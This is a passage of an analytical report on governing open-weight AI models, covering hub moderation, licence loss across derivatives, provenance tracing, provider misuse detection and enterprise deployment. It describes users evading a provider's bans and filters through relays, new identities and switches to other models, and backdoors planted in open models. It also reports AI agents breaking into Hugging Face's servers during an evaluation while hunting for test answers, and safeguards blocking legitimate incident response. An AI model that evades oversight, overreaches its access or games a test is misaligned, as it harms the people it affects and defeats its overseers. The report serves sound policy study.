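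Hugging Face has removed models inconsistently before. According to Transformer's *Why is Hugging Face hosting tools to make deepfake porn*, the company removed some but not all of the models in the article after the publication sent it the links. Because it had the links, it can't have overlooked the rest.

A rule based on stated purpose is also easy to get around, since an uploader can rename a hacking model "unrestricted" without changing the weights. The rule mostly regulates how models are advertised. That still has some value, because a beginner who searches for a hacking model will find fewer of them.

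### Whether use restrictions survive copying

A developer's licence could give a hub another reason to remove a derivative. In their licences, some developers forbid uses such as surveillance or making malware, and expect anyone who adapts the model to pass the restrictions on. But the weights don't include the licence, so whoever adapts the model has to state it again when they upload a new version.

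Xu, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *A governance horizon for ethical-use constraints in open-weight AI models*, measured how often this happens. They collected information on 2,142,823 repositories, every public model they could retrieve from Hugging Face in October 2025. They used declared parents, descriptions and file names to identify 1,033,781 links between parent models and derivatives. They then traced 133,812 descendants of 1,916 original models whose licences restricted harmful uses, following them for up to ten generations, where a generation is one round of modifying a model and uploading the result.

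A program checked the licence information for restrictions on use. On a test set of 200 licences, 96% of those it flagged contained restrictions, and it found 91% of the licences that had them.

The share of descendants that still showed a restriction halved every 1.31 generations. At that rate, about 59% of the original share remains after one generation, 35% after two and 20% after three.

Xu and colleagues also examined how often public information was enough to determine which restrictions applied to a model. It was enough for only 38% of models after one generation. The share then hovered around half for three generations, before falling to 26% at the sixth and 9% at the seventh. They call the point where it drops below 20% the "governance horizon", and put it at seven generations. This understates the problem, because public information was already insufficient for most direct descendants.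 The horizon also measures only the available evidence, and a restriction may still legally apply to an adapter after it no longer appears on the model's page.

Licence restrictions hold up better in ordinary software than in models. In packages for the programming language Python, they weakened over the first two steps and then levelled off. Xu and colleagues think this is because software packages list the other packages they depend on in a form that programs can read.

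Other audits found similar losses of licence terms. *AI Supply Chain Galaxy* (2026) identified 119,898 models, about 13.2% of those it examined, that did not keep the restrictive terms of the models they were derived from. For example, someone who adapts Meta's Llama 3 might release the result under the permissive Apache 2.0 licence. Terms are also lost when people build models into applications. *Don't Trust the Label* found that licences written specifically for machine learning are kept at that step only 4.2% of the time.

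Many models never had such a restriction. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* found that 61.4% of the top 500 models use permissive open-source licences. *New Tools are Needed for Tracking Adherence to AI Model Behavioral Use* (2025) lists Alibaba's Qwen among the prominent families whose licences don't restrict harmful uses. According to 10a Labs, Qwen derivatives make up about 30% of the repositories it connected with removing refusals. Losing a restriction matters mainly to honest companies, which need to know what they may do, and to a hub that wants a clear reason to take something down.

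Hugging Face could reduce the losses by changing what it requires of uploaders. Xu and colleagues simulated three policies. Two copied missing terms from a model's ancestors, and neither moved the horizon until Hugging Face enforced it for more than half of the models with missing information, mainly because many of these models have no ancestor with a clear licence. The third policy required every model to have a declared licence, and treated a model as restricted if its ancestors gave no answer. At 75% enforcement, it moved the horizon to about 20 generations on average, though individual runs varied widely.

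Part of that improvement comes from treating every unclear model as restricted by default, which produces an answer but not necessarily the right one. Some developers would find restrictions on their models that they never chose.

### Tracing a model's ancestors

If Hugging Face knew each model's ancestry, it could look for copies of a model it had removed and warn people when someone discovers a flaw in a model they adapted. The easiest evidence to get is the parent model that the uploader declares. Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg (2025), in *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem*, built family trees covering 1.86 million models on Hugging Face and found that models in the same family tend to have similar descriptions and other metadata. Declared parents are useful for studying the whole site but much less reliable for catching uploaders who want to hide where a model came from, because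 they can leave the parent out or name a different one.

A hash works better for exact copies. It is a short code computed from a file's contents, and if two files have the same hash, they are almost certainly identical. KIberblick used a hash to recognise the malicious file on Ollama without downloading it, and Hugging Face could use hashes to block people from uploading a removed file again. But any change to the file produces a different hash, so the block would miss the compressed copies that people routinely make to run models on smaller computers.

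Fingerprinting can recognise a model after some changes by comparing features of its weights or answers with those of known models. *Towards Imputation of Pre-Trained Language Model Metadata using Semantic Fingerprinting* (2026) uses the method to fill in information uploaders left out. *Provenance Signatures for Low Rank Adaptations of Image Diffusion Models* (2026) covers a harder case, in which someone adapts a published image model and claims it is a different one. Further training may remove the fingerprint from the model's outputs, so an auditor who sees only those can miss the connection, whereas Hugging Face can compare the weights themselves. A resemblance is still better grounds for a closer look than for automatic removal, since a mistake would punish an innocent uploader.

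Developers can also mark a model before they publish it. A cryptographic signature lets people check that a file came from the developer and that nobody has changed it since. It does little to identify a derivative, because the signature no longer matches once someone modifies the file. A mark hidden in the weights might survive some modifications, but someone willing to remove a model's refusals may try to remove the mark too. Xu and colleagues recommend both kinds of marking but consider them "technically nascent", and Casper and colleagues list tracing a model's origins as an open problem in open-weight safety.

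However well these methods work, they only establish where a model came from, which is the same for a hospital's version of GLM-5.3 and a criminal's.

### What a removal achieves

Alan Woodward, a cybersecurity expert at the University of Surrey, told Stokel-Walker that determined criminals could strip a model's safeguards themselves, but said this differs from offering stripped models to everyone. When a hub removes stripped models, it takes away that easy access, and ranking them lower in search results may have some of the same effect.

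10a Labs concludes that removing original models from Hugging Face hardly reduces the supply, because people make copies of them. It found that people repackaged each original about 2.4 times on average, usually from a different account and in a format that runs on ordinary computers. One account that had made 936 of these copies has since disappeared from Hugging Face, but according to 10a Labs, further copies of them remain available elsewhere.

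Repackaging is far more concentrated than the original work. Three accounts made 52% of the copies, so 10a Labs argues that changing what those accounts do would affect supply much more than acting against the many people who make originals. This is a good reason to start with those accounts, but not necessarily to close them. One of the three has converted more than 26,000 models, and only 6% of its output had refusals removed. Hugging Face could ask it to skip certain models without restricting its other work. Others could also take over the work, since much of it is automated.

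Uploads may also move to other sites. When the image-model site Civitai banned models of real people in 2025, users re-uploaded thousands of them to Hugging Face, according to 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People*. Civitai had announced the ban in advance, which was fair to uploaders but gave them time to save everything. Philipp Emanuel Weidmann, who develops the Heretic tool, told NPR that he is working to keep it available if hubs start removing abliterated models. Many applications already get their models from sources other than Hugging Face. Of the 1,643 applications that 10a Labs found using uncensored models, 43% mentioned Ollama in their instructions and 14% mentioned downloading directly from Hugging Face.

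Removal also hurts people with good reasons to use these models. Noam Schwartz, who runs the AI security company Alice, told NPR that they can help with catching criminals and with cybersecurity research. Samuel Hunter, a terrorism researcher, said that police might use one to simulate a possible attack. But Catherine Flick, a professor of ethics and games technology, thinks the benefits don't outweigh the risks, 何 (2026) reports in *Hugging Face遭揭露藏網絡攻擊AI模型 開源安全風險浮現*. In the same article, the AI researcher Andrew Arditi, whose work helped make abliteration possible, calls for a middle way between full control by developers and removing nearly every restriction.

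One compromise is gating, which Hugging Face already has the means to do. If it required a verified account to download a model stripped of refusals, researchers could still get the model, casual users would face an obstacle, and there would be a record of who downloaded it. The record wouldn't cover copies passed on to others, but Hugging Face would still learn more from it than from an anonymous download count. Removing the models outright may instead push them to places where nobody can count downloads.

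The argument for removal is stronger for models openly advertised for illegal hacking. The policy already forbids them, and a security team can usually do its work with a model that isn't advertised as producing working ransomware.

### Keeping the platform open

Hugging Face worries that it will have to become less open, mainly because of attacks on its own systems. In summer 2026, OpenAI's AI agents broke into its servers during a security test. Hackers later got into other services that developers of open models use. According to Clubic, Irene Solaiman, the company's head of public policy, fears that repeated attacks will force open platforms to restrict access, for example by letting only verified members publish models or by checking developers' backgrounds before giving them certain functions. She described Hugging Face as necessarily permissive towards contributors, even if a few troublemakers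 cause problems for the rest.

Verification would also make moderation easier, because someone whose account Hugging Face had closed couldn't simply open another. But independent researchers and hobbyists, who are much of the reason for having an open hub, would find it harder to take part. So far Hugging Face has tightened its internal security, with more monitoring and shorter-lived access credentials for administrators. Solaiman acknowledges that not every platform can afford such monitoring.

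Hugging Face may soon have more money, some of which could pay for moderators. In September 2026 NVIDIA agreed to buy it for about $12.93 billion and promised to keep it open to the whole AI industry. Eastern Eye's *Nvidia is spending $12.9bn on Hugging Face* reports that Hugging Face had approached NVIDIA because it needed more resources, and that the sale should close in the first half of 2027 if regulators approve it.

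However, NVIDIA's interests don't clearly favour stricter moderation. It sells the chips that open models run on and publishes open models itself. If the sale goes through, it will also decide which models the largest hub removes.

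## What inference providers can detect: hosted models compared with rented and local hardware

Unlike a model hub, an inference provider receives every request its customers send, so it can detect misuse that a hub can't, as long as it monitors those requests and the people misusing its models don't move elsewhere. The most detailed public account of such detection comes from Anthropic's 2026 investigation of Claude users whose work could support biological weapons development.

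### What Anthropic saw, and what it could stop

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes activity the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, including five cases in biology. The people involved were working scientists, and Anthropic does not claim they intended harm. It withheld their names, institutions and countries. The same research might lead to a vaccine or a weapon, so the cases are better evidence of how a provider handles ambiguous work than of whether it would catch a terrorist.

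In May 2026 an automated filter blocked a request for help with a grant application. The proposed research could have made a virus more dangerous, and a military institute was going to carry it out. This combination worried Anthropic enough to investigate who was behind the request. It found a platform that gave dozens of life scientists access to Claude from countries where Anthropic doesn't offer it. The platform sent its traffic through the United States to hide its users' location. It also used a service with zero data retention, which means that nobody keeps the prompts and answers after the model has processed them. The platform's developers, however, also used Claude outside that service, through resellers and fake accounts, which is apparently how Anthropic learned who their customers were.

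Anthropic banned the accounts, helped take down the relays that hid the traffic, and informed other AI companies and governments. The operator regained access within days and was soon using ordinary consumer subscriptions under new identities. The scientists could still reach Claude through partners that kept no data. The developers also changed the platform to send biology requests to other companies' more permissive models, and wrote a test that failed if such a request reached Claude. Claude wrote much of this code because the developers had described the task as fixing excessive refusals.

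In another case, the account details were more suspicious than the requests. Someone had opened the account with a randomly generated email address and logged in through proxies that a banned group of accounts had also used. Anthropic found that the account belonged to a reseller with more than a dozen customers, who exchanged tens of thousands of messages with Claude in a few days. One customer drafted an entire grant application on poxviruses in about an hour. The filter let it through because the project focused on weakening the virus.

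A researcher who studied bird flu exchanged thousands of messages with Claude over several weeks. The researcher used only Anthropic's weakest models because the filters on the stronger ones blocked this kind of work. Anthropic judged that the researcher got mainly clerical help.

The last two cases involved toxins that could become either medicines or weapons. Anthropic had designed its filter to stop novices from copying known biological weapons, so the filter hardly interfered with this research on new compounds. One of the researchers told Claude to keep the identity of the substances vague in progress reports. Anthropic eventually banned the accounts in both cases for using Claude from unsupported countries, which was easier to establish than the researchers' intent.

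### The same people on an open-weight model

Suppose these scientists had used an open-weight model such as GLM-5.3. They could have reached it through a managed cloud service, where a large cloud company runs the model for its customers, or through an independent inference provider such as Fireworks. They could also have rented a server and installed the model themselves, or run it on their own machine. The table shows which of Anthropic's clues would have remained in each case. For the two hosted services, whether they keep prompts matters more than how large they are.

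| Clue | Host that keeps prompts | Host with zero retention | Server rental company | Own machine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A worrying request | Visible | Visible on arrival, if a filter checks it | Not normally visible | Visible only to the user |
| A pattern over several weeks | Visible | Mostly lost | Not normally visible | Visible only to the user |
| Links between accounts | Visible in logins and payments | The same | The same | No accounts to link |
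| A disguised location | Sometimes visible | The same | The same | Nothing to disguise |
| What the company can stop | Access through the account | The same | The rental | Nothing |

A host that keeps prompts could in principle do everything Anthropic did. But Anthropic started with a filter made for biology, and a provider of open-weight models would have to build or adopt one. The provider also can't rely on the model to refuse, particularly if customers can upload modified versions. A provider that lawfully serves the toxin researchers' countries would have had no location rule to enforce against them, and would have had to decide whether the research itself was unacceptable.

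With zero retention, a provider can still block a request as it arrives, but its staff can't read earlier requests. That history matters when no single message looks harmful. Anthropic found that a Chinese company had used Claude to run more than 4,700 fake people on dating apps, who talked with at least 25,000 users over two weeks. The instructions to the model looked like those of an ordinary companion app, and the deception became clear only when investigators looked at the whole operation.

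A server rental company usually sees the customer's account, the payments, the type of hardware and the amount of traffic. In that data, a virologist's server may look much like one that runs a shop's customer service. The company could inspect the machine, but customers rent servers on the understanding that it normally won't. The bird flu researcher used a rented server in the United States to hide their location, and a Russia-based team developing autonomous attack drones rented a graphics processor to train a model. In both cases, Anthropic learned the purpose from what the customers asked Claude.

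Banning an account does not stop a model that runs on someone's own machine. Anthropic found that someone, probably a consultant to Mali's state intelligence service, had used Claude to build a surveillance system covering roughly 25 million SIM cards. Anthropic banned the account, but the finished system ran on local models and kept working. Anthropic knew about those models only because the user had built the system with Claude. If the user had run open-weight models on their own hardware from the start, no provider would have seen the prompts.

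### What services promise and what they enforce

A service whose published policy forbids misuse may still do little to find it. The evidence of enforcement is strongest for Anthropic. According to Business Today's *Anthropic may ask for your ID to use Claude* (2026), the company's stated grounds for a ban include repeated violations of its usage policy, creating an account from an unsupported location, and being under 18. In April 2026 it began asking some users to verify their identity.

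Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting* (2026) also lists 1.45 million banned accounts for the second half of 2025, and an updated version lists 11.4 million for the first half of 2026, nearly eight times as many. The company clearly enforces its rules on a large scale, but you can't tell from these figures what share of misuse it catches, because they cover violations of all its terms and one person can have many accounts. For example, an Iranian who built tools for spying on people in Iran spread the work over accounts in 16 single-person organisations.

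Fireworks' published policies put more weight on privacy. ConductAtlas' *Change record* (2026), which tracks changes to Fireworks' privacy policy, lists promises not to train AI on users' data unless they opt in, to give users control over access and deletion, and to retain no data for open models. These commitments are valuable to a law firm or a hospital. They also mean that Fireworks would have to catch most misuse as it happens, because it normally has no stored prompts to search later. Outsiders can't tell from these commitments whether Fireworks uses a filter to check prompts before discarding them.

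At Amazon, a large cloud company, there is some evidence of what happens when the person using an account isn't its owner. Infobae's *Una ola de ciberataques afecta a plataformas de inteligencia artificial* (2026) reports on two companies whose access keys hackers had stolen. An access key is a code that lets software send requests on a customer's account. The security firm Wiz traced what happened:

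1. Within 30 minutes of the theft, someone sent a single request from a home internet address to test the keys of several organisations.
2. For the next few days, one of the keys received between 14 and 120 requests a day, probably to check that it still worked.
3. On the fourth day the heavy use began. Over 30 hours the key sent about 800,000 requests to Bedrock, Amazon's service for running AI models, and about 90% of them succeeded.
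4. The use stopped when the company that owned the key fixed the problem.

The other key had restrictions, but it was still used for more than a million successful requests in 13 hours, all from one address. Together the two cases cost over $100,000 at list prices.

Identity checks would not have helped here, because the accounts belonged to real companies. A limit on sudden increases in usage might have helped, without requiring anyone to read prompts. The thieves seem mainly to have wanted to resell access, but a stolen key also hides what a buyer does with it. Anthropic describes criminals who used a stolen key for about three weeks to attack other organisations, including a French retail chain.

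Routers, which pass requests on to other companies' models, make it harder still to know who is asking. The provider may know only which router sent a request, and the user may not know which company will handle it. Anthropic reports that DeepSeek, Xiaomi and Moonshot sent users' conversations with their models to Claude and trained on the answers. Many of these users had come through routing services popular in the United States and Europe. The conversations included names, email addresses and company data from hundreds of people. Anthropic thinks sending them to Claude probably broke the three companies' own terms. Anthropic competes with all three, so its account deserves some caution, but anyone who uses a router does face the risk that the company running the model will keep their data, even if the router doesn't.

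### How much misuse anyone would notice

To estimate how much misuse gets noticed, multiply the share of misuse in each channel by the detection rate there, and add up the results:

share noticed = (share in channel 1 × detection rate 1) + (share in channel 2 × detection rate 2) + …

Hosts can get better at detecting misuse and still notice less of it if enough misuse moves to local machines. Suppose that 30% of misuse takes place on monitored hosts, which catch half of it, and that nobody notices misuse elsewhere. The share noticed is 0.30 × 0.50, or 15%. If the hosts improve and catch 90%, but half of the misuse on them moves to local machines, only 15% of misuse is still on the hosts, and the share noticed falls to 0.15 × 0.90, or 13.5%.

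These numbers are invented, and nobody has measured the real ones. In this example, stricter monitoring raises the share of misusers the provider notices only if fewer than about 44% of them leave. A provider that wants to know whether stricter monitoring works should therefore track how many suspicious customers leave as well as how many it catches.

The share noticed is also a poor measure of harm, because some people who leave a monitored host may give up. They may lack the hardware to run a good model or the skill to set one up, or they may lose interest. The table starts with 100 attempts at misuse and adds a case in which 6 of the 15 people who leave the hosts give up.

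| Situation | Attempts on hosts | Attempts elsewhere | Noticed | Unnoticed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hosts catch 50% | 30 | 70 | 15 | 85 |
| Hosts catch 90%, and 15 people switch to local machines | 15 | 85 | 13.5 | 86.5 |
| Hosts catch 90%, 9 people switch and 6 give up | 15 | 79 | 13.5 | 80.5 |

In the last row, the hosts still notice fewer attempts than at the start, but unnoticed attempts have also fallen, from 85 to 80.5. Two people giving up would be enough to bring that number below 85. Those who continue may also get less help. The bird flu researcher kept using Claude, but filters had restricted them to models that Anthropic considered much less useful for expert work.

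The people who give up are probably the least committed, so friction should deter casual fraudsters more than it deters a state laboratory. Organised groups can also pay someone else to deal with the friction. The scientists on the platform that Anthropic found didn't have to look for a more permissive model, because the developers had built the switch to one into the service. Once someone has a working local setup, they can easily use it again without being observed.

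The formula also doesn't account for people who use several channels in one case of misuse. Such combinations can help investigators. The consultant in Mali and a defence researcher in China both used Claude alongside models on their own or their customer's hardware, and Anthropic learned of the local models from its own records. The dating company used one AI provider for conversations and others for pictures and suggested replies. Anthropic gave those other providers the relevant details so they could act on what it had detected.

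Detecting misuse doesn't necessarily stop it. The platform's operator returned within days of the bans. Anthropic's cases show people moving to other companies' models and to weaker versions of Claude, but they are little help in estimating how many would move to local machines, because Anthropic can't see those who leave completely.

### What NIST found about monitoring

CAISI published *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (NIST AI 800-4) in March 2026. For the report, Rao, Keller and colleagues (2026) reviewed 87 papers and held three workshops in spring 2025, the largest with 157 participants. They collected the problems that practitioners described but did not test how well any company monitors its systems. The report also covers much more than misuse, such as whether a system continues to work properly and how it affects its users.

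Several findings help explain why detection by inference providers is so patchy. Developers, hosts and providers each have only part of the information they need. Logs are often scattered over many machines, which makes it hard to reconstruct what happened. Few organisations seem to check whether users break their terms of service. One workshop participant said that people can adapt models to produce child sexual abuse material, and that many organisations aren't monitoring for it. This is one person's impression, but nobody at the workshops or in the literature offered better evidence in the form of good figures.

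Participants also said that open-weight models are harder to monitor and impossible to take back. They left open who should monitor the models and who should act on the findings.

Rao and colleagues report that monitoring can be expensive, and that companies have little reason to build it unless their customers want it. Inference providers that run the same open-weight model compete largely on price. A provider that pays for investigators has to charge more or earn less, and some of its customers may prefer a competitor that promises not to monitor them. An industry-wide standard would reduce this disadvantage, but participants said that monitoring still lacks trusted standards.

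Even a willing provider may not be able to tell others what it has seen. Activity logs can contain personal data that the provider can't legally share without consent, and its contracts with business customers may forbid sharing. This is a serious limit when someone splits a project across several providers, because each may see only a harmless-looking part. Rao and colleagues also found that companies disagree about what counts as an AI incident and have no central place to report one.

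### Whether providers should read prompts

People tell AI models about their illnesses, legal problems and business plans, and most of them have done nothing to justify an investigation. Reading prompts to find the few people who misuse a model also exposes everyone else's private information. Rao and colleagues note that even records without names can identify someone through the times and details of their activity.

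Stored prompts can also leak. In October 2026 hackers broke into Fireworks and obtained conversations between Notion, a workplace software product, and its users. UA.News' *Cyberattack on Fireworks AI exposed Notion customers’ chats* reports that about 1% of Notion's users were affected, and that the transcripts contained everything they had typed and every answer stored in the chat. 杨 (2026), in *Fireworks AI更新安全事件通报*, reports that Fireworks found no evidence that prompts or answers had leaked from its inference service, where it keeps no data by default. But Notion also sent material to Fireworks for sorting, so that customers could learn how they used AI, and zero retention did not cover that work.

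Anthropic draws the opposite lesson from its biology cases, arguing that providers of powerful biological models need to keep some data and verify who their users are, because a filter can't distinguish a medical researcher from a weapons researcher when both ask the same question. Anthropic has a commercial interest in this conclusion, since developers of closed models can require such checks and developers of open ones can't. But the toxin cases support it fairly well. The filter allowed most of the work, and details such as the instruction to keep the substances vague looked suspicious only in context.

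Providers can monitor misuse without having staff read everything. A filter can check each request in memory and keep only those it flags. This protects most users, though it would probably have missed the toxin researchers. A provider can also look for suspicious accounts before looking at any prompts, as with the reseller who had a random email address. Or it can use software to summarise groups of conversations, as Anthropic's Clio does. Rao and colleagues note that more detailed summaries offer less privacy, and that Clio can't establish why someone made a request.

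Identity checks could discourage people from opening dozens of fake accounts, but they also give the provider more sensitive documents to protect, and anyone using a stolen API key can bypass them.

The most reasonable compromise is to match the checks to the danger. Anthropic proposes "trusted access programs" that would offer the riskiest biological capabilities only to verified users. Everyone else could use a filtered model and give up less privacy. An inference provider could do the same with an open-weight model, requiring identification and limited data retention only for customers who want the biology filter switched off. People with enough hardware could avoid these checks by running the model themselves, so the compromise would work better for the largest models, which fewer people can run.

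Some customers have good reasons to avoid providers altogether. For example, a company that has had a break-in may not want to send its security logs to anyone else. According to its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), Hugging Face investigated the July intrusion into its systems largely with its own AI. Moving to local hardware is therefore weak evidence of bad intent, and a policy that treated it as suspicious would mostly affect innocent people.

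### The Fireworks breach and customers' unreleased weights

Providers have to guard against outsiders as well as dishonest customers. Theft matters little for weights that are already public, but customers also use providers to fine-tune models, and the fine-tuned weights may not be public.

*AI company Fireworks says hackers stole data, billing info during October breaches* (Greig, 2026) describes two break-ins. On 6 October, Fireworks discovered that a criminal group had got into a limited number of customer accounts. The group took secrets, such as the keys that let one program use another. On 23 October, criminals attacked a cloud company that hosted Fireworks' research machines. The next day they used the access they had gained to reach Fireworks' development systems and run their own program, which exposed more customer data. UNN's *Nvidia-backed startup Fireworks AI hacked for the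 second time in several weeks* reports that they reached tens of thousands of files.

Fireworks first believed that the October intruders had obtained only stored secrets. According to TechRadar's *Uber data breach sees hackers steal license information on thousands of drivers*, Fireworks later found that they had also accessed account and billing information and, for a small group of customers, datasets and "incomplete models". 杨 describes the incomplete models as unfinished model weights. Uber was among the affected companies, and the data included the driving licence details of nearly 7,900 people in three American states.

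The criminals apparently wanted keys they could sell, and nothing suggests they wanted the weights for an attack. But unfinished weights could be valuable to someone else. Suppose a security company fine-tunes GLM-5.3 to find flaws in hospital software and decides the result is too dangerous to publish. If hackers copy it from the provider, they get the improved abilities despite the company's decision, without paying for the training, and they can run the model where nobody sees the requests.

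The model might also be less safe than the finished version if it hasn't had its refusal training. A model trained on private records may repeat parts of them to anyone who prompts it in the right way.

The NIST draft asks compute providers to protect weights from theft, and this still applies to customers' private derivatives. 杨 reports that after the breach, Fireworks replaced compromised credentials, removed unnecessary access rights and separated the affected systems from the rest. It also moved some training jobs to an isolated environment with extra protection, and temporarily stopped customers from uploading and downloading datasets themselves for certain jobs. These measures make sense, but the second break-in began at another company, so a customer with sensitive weights needs to know who hosts its provider's machines, including development machines, and whether anyone there can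 reach the files. The customer can also ask the provider to delete the weights when a job ends, so that hackers can't steal them from the provider later.

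## What a deployer knows that others do not: the Hugging Face breach and the Microsoft and NVIDIA guidance

A deployer usually knows why its users are asking a model for help, which an inference provider may be unable to tell from the requests alone. Hugging Face was in this position in July 2026, when its security staff asked commercial AI models to help investigate a breach of the company's systems. Safeguards blocked the requests, so the staff switched to an open-weight model on the company's own servers. Three months later, Microsoft and NVIDIA published advice on the responsibilities an organisation takes on when it runs such a model itself.

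### The investigation that safeguards blocked

Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July. A system of AI agents had reached some internal datasets and several credentials, and the company didn't yet know whose system it was. It found no sign of tampering with the public models on its site. Five days later OpenAI (2026) announced that its own models had broken in during an evaluation. Sherman (2026), in *What the OpenAI-Hugging Face incident reveals about US-China AI interdependence*, identifies them as GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable model. According to SANS Internet Storm Center's *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model*, OpenAI had reduced the models' refusals to measure their full capabilities, and the models were looking for the answers to the test.

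The agents left a log of more than 17,000 events. Hugging Face wanted to use AI to reconstruct the timeline, identify the affected credentials and separate real damage from decoys, which meant giving a model large amounts of the attacker's actual commands and code. Staff first tried leading models through commercial APIs, but the providers' safeguards blocked the requests. CBS News gives Claude Opus and Fable as examples, and reports that the safeguards misclassified reverse engineering as an attempt to exploit a flaw. Hugging Face then ran GLM-5.2 on its own servers and finished in hours work that would usually take days.

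Hugging Face complained that the safeguards "cannot distinguish an incident responder from an attacker". The safeguards probably couldn't have done so from the text alone, because an attacker could paste in the same commands and claim to be investigating a break-in. Hugging Face knew that its detection system had raised the alarm, that the servers in the log were its own and that the people asking were its security staff. By running the model itself, it could act on this knowledge without having to prove it to the provider in the middle of an emergency.

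It also kept the log private. The log referred to stolen credentials, so sending it to another company would have created a further risk.

GLM-5.2's weak safeguards, a reason for concern in SaferAI's tests, were probably part of what made it useful to Hugging Face.

A criminal who runs GLM-5.2 at home avoids the same refusals, and can remove any that are built into the model. Self-hosting replaces the provider's judgement with the user's, which is an improvement only if the user is honest and competent.

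### What the breach says about open weights

Fortune (2026) reported that Hugging Face's switch to a Chinese model attracted more attention than the attack. Supporters of open models soon cited the incident as evidence for their position. In *Industry Leaders Unite in Open Secure AI Alliance*, NVIDIA argued that the breach showed defenders need open, frontier-level systems, though it conceded that people can misuse open models too.

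Hugging Face needed a capable model that would read attack logs, and a closed provider could have supplied one by approving Hugging Face's security team in advance. Microsoft's *From capability to responsibility* (2026) mentions a programme of this kind, Trusted Access for Cyber, on which Microsoft works with OpenAI. Approval would have dealt with the refusals, but the logs would still have left Hugging Face, and a company that hadn't applied before the attack might have had to wait.

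Hugging Face wrote that its experience was not an argument against safety measures on hosted models, and it passed its complaints on to the providers. It advised other defenders to choose and check a model they can run on their own servers before they need it.

Defenders who rely on a provider also depend on whoever can put pressure on that provider. OpenMined's *Hugging Face had to leave the commercial APIs* describes how the US government used a nominally voluntary review to delay releases by OpenAI and Anthropic in summer 2026. It cites reporting that this intervention was pushing some developers towards open weights, because nobody can switch those off.

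### What falls to the organisation that runs the weights

In October 2026, Microsoft and NVIDIA published a joint paper for companies that run open-weight models in their own business. Scovetta (2026) announced it for Microsoft in *Managing open-weight model risk in enterprise deployments*. According to Help Net Security's *With open-weight AI, more of the security burden falls on enterprises*, the paper's main point is that closed models often come with guardrails and security monitoring from the provider, while open-weight models often arrive as bare files, so whoever runs them has to supply these protections.

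The law firm Cooley warns in *Unlocking the Weights* (2026) that companies hosting a model themselves may have no provider that has agreed to cover legal claims over harmful, inaccurate or discriminatory answers. The table shows who handles each control.

| Control | Closed model used through an API | Open-weight model on the deployer's own servers |
|---|---|---|
| Integrity of the model file | The provider loads its own file | The deployer checks what it downloaded |
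| Refusals in the weights | The provider maintains them | The deployer inherits them and can weaken them by accident |
| Filters on requests and answers | The provider usually runs some | The deployer chooses and runs them |
| Monitoring | The provider watches traffic from many customers | The deployer watches its own traffic |
| Response to a new attack method | The provider can update the service for everyone | The deployer has to hear of it and respond |
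| Cover for legal claims | The contract may include it | Often nobody offers it |
| The deployer's own users and tools | The deployer | The deployer |

The last row is the same in both columns, so a company that buys access to a closed model still has to manage some of the misuse risk itself. It knows its users and decides what the model can reach, and the provider has little control over either.

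Microsoft and NVIDIA sort the risks into five categories, which they divide into 30 more specific types. In a shop's customer chatbot, they might look like this:

- **Cybersecurity:** someone tricks the chatbot into misusing the order system.
- **Data protection:** the chatbot reveals one customer's address to another.
- **Content:** it writes threats or a scam email for a user.
- **Human and AI interaction:** a customer trusts its confident but dangerous advice on wiring a lamp.
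- **Bias:** it treats complaints in poor English as less serious.

Only some of these involve misuse. A chatbot can give bad advice about wiring without anyone intending harm, and a company that prepares only for malicious users will miss it.

The two companies also argue that "weight openness alone does not determine an AI system's risk", since much depends on how the system is used and what safeguards surround it. This is reasonable for the honest businesses they are addressing, but much less reassuring about people who download a model to misuse it, because they won't add the safeguards. Both companies also benefit if businesses feel comfortable running open models, since NVIDIA sells chips and Microsoft sells cloud services.

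### Why the source of a file comes before its behaviour

Microsoft and NVIDIA advise companies to "establish provenance before behavior", that is, to confirm where a model came from before testing what it does. Someone may have modified the model and re-uploaded it before the company downloads it. A model with weakened protections can be just as good at ordinary tasks, so a company could easily miss the change.

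Deliberate tampering is even harder to find. One form is a backdoor, which is behaviour that appears only in response to a particular trigger. The security company ProjectDiscovery hid one in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open-weight model from Alibaba. When the researchers used the model in a coding tool, the trigger caused it to disclose a project's credentials. They needed only a public dataset and a rented graphics processor. In another study, Pillar Security and Fujitsu Research of Europe planted a lasting backdoor by changing about 0.02% of a model's weights.

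A company could run thousands of ordinary tests on such a model without hitting the trigger. A signature check would show that the file was not the one the developer published, even if nobody knew the trigger.

For this check, the developer computes a hash of the files and signs it with a private key that only the developer holds. Anyone can then use the matching public key to confirm that the signature belongs to those files. The Coalition for Secure AI (2025), an industry group, presents signing as the basis for trust between model producers and users. NVIDIA signs the models in its NIM packages, which bundle a model with the software to run it, so that customers can check them before use.

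Users can't tell from a valid signature whether the developer deserves trust. Researchers at the security company F5 Labs point out that users can't rule out fine-tuning for hidden purposes. If the original developer planted a backdoor, the signature would still match.

Many models have no signature, and Microsoft and NVIDIA recommend recording a missing signature as an open risk. A company can also look for other evidence of a model's origin. For example, Cisco's free Model Provenance Kit first compares the structure of two models to see whether they are related, according to Help Net Security's *Cisco releases open-source toolkit for verifying AI model lineage* (2026). Similarity is weaker evidence than a signature, because a tampered copy also resembles the original.

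### A furniture retailer's chatbot

Suppose a furniture retailer with 300 employees wants a chatbot that answers questions, looks up orders and issues small refunds. It downloads an open-weight model, fine-tunes it on past customer conversations and runs it on rented servers. The table lists eight steps the retailer could take, the risk each one reduces and the risk that remains.

| Step | Risk it reduces | What it cannot reach |
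|---|---|---|
| Check the signature | A tampered or fake copy | Flaws or backdoors from the original developer |
| Retest after fine-tuning | Refusals that the retailer weakened by accident | Hidden triggers and attacks that nobody has thought of |
| Filter requests and answers | Harmful requests that the model would answer | Misuse that looks like ordinary shopping |
| Limit the tools | Theft or data leaks through a manipulated model | Harmful text, and abuse within the limits |
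| Require accounts | Anonymous and repeated abuse | Stolen accounts and new identities |
| Keep logs | Patterns that no single message reveals | What a user does with an answer elsewhere |
| Accept complaints | Harm that the retailer's own systems missed | Victims who can't connect the harm to the chatbot |
| Suspend users | Further misuse through this chatbot | The same person running the same model at home |

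The retailer should get the developer's public key for checking the model files from somewhere other than the download page, since someone who replaced the files there could replace the key too. It should also keep the exact version it checked. *A (Security) Primer for Open Source AI* warns that if the retailer always fetches the latest version under the same name, a later download may be unsafe even if the first was clean. The hub's scans help detect malware and unsafe file formats but don't show how the model behaves.

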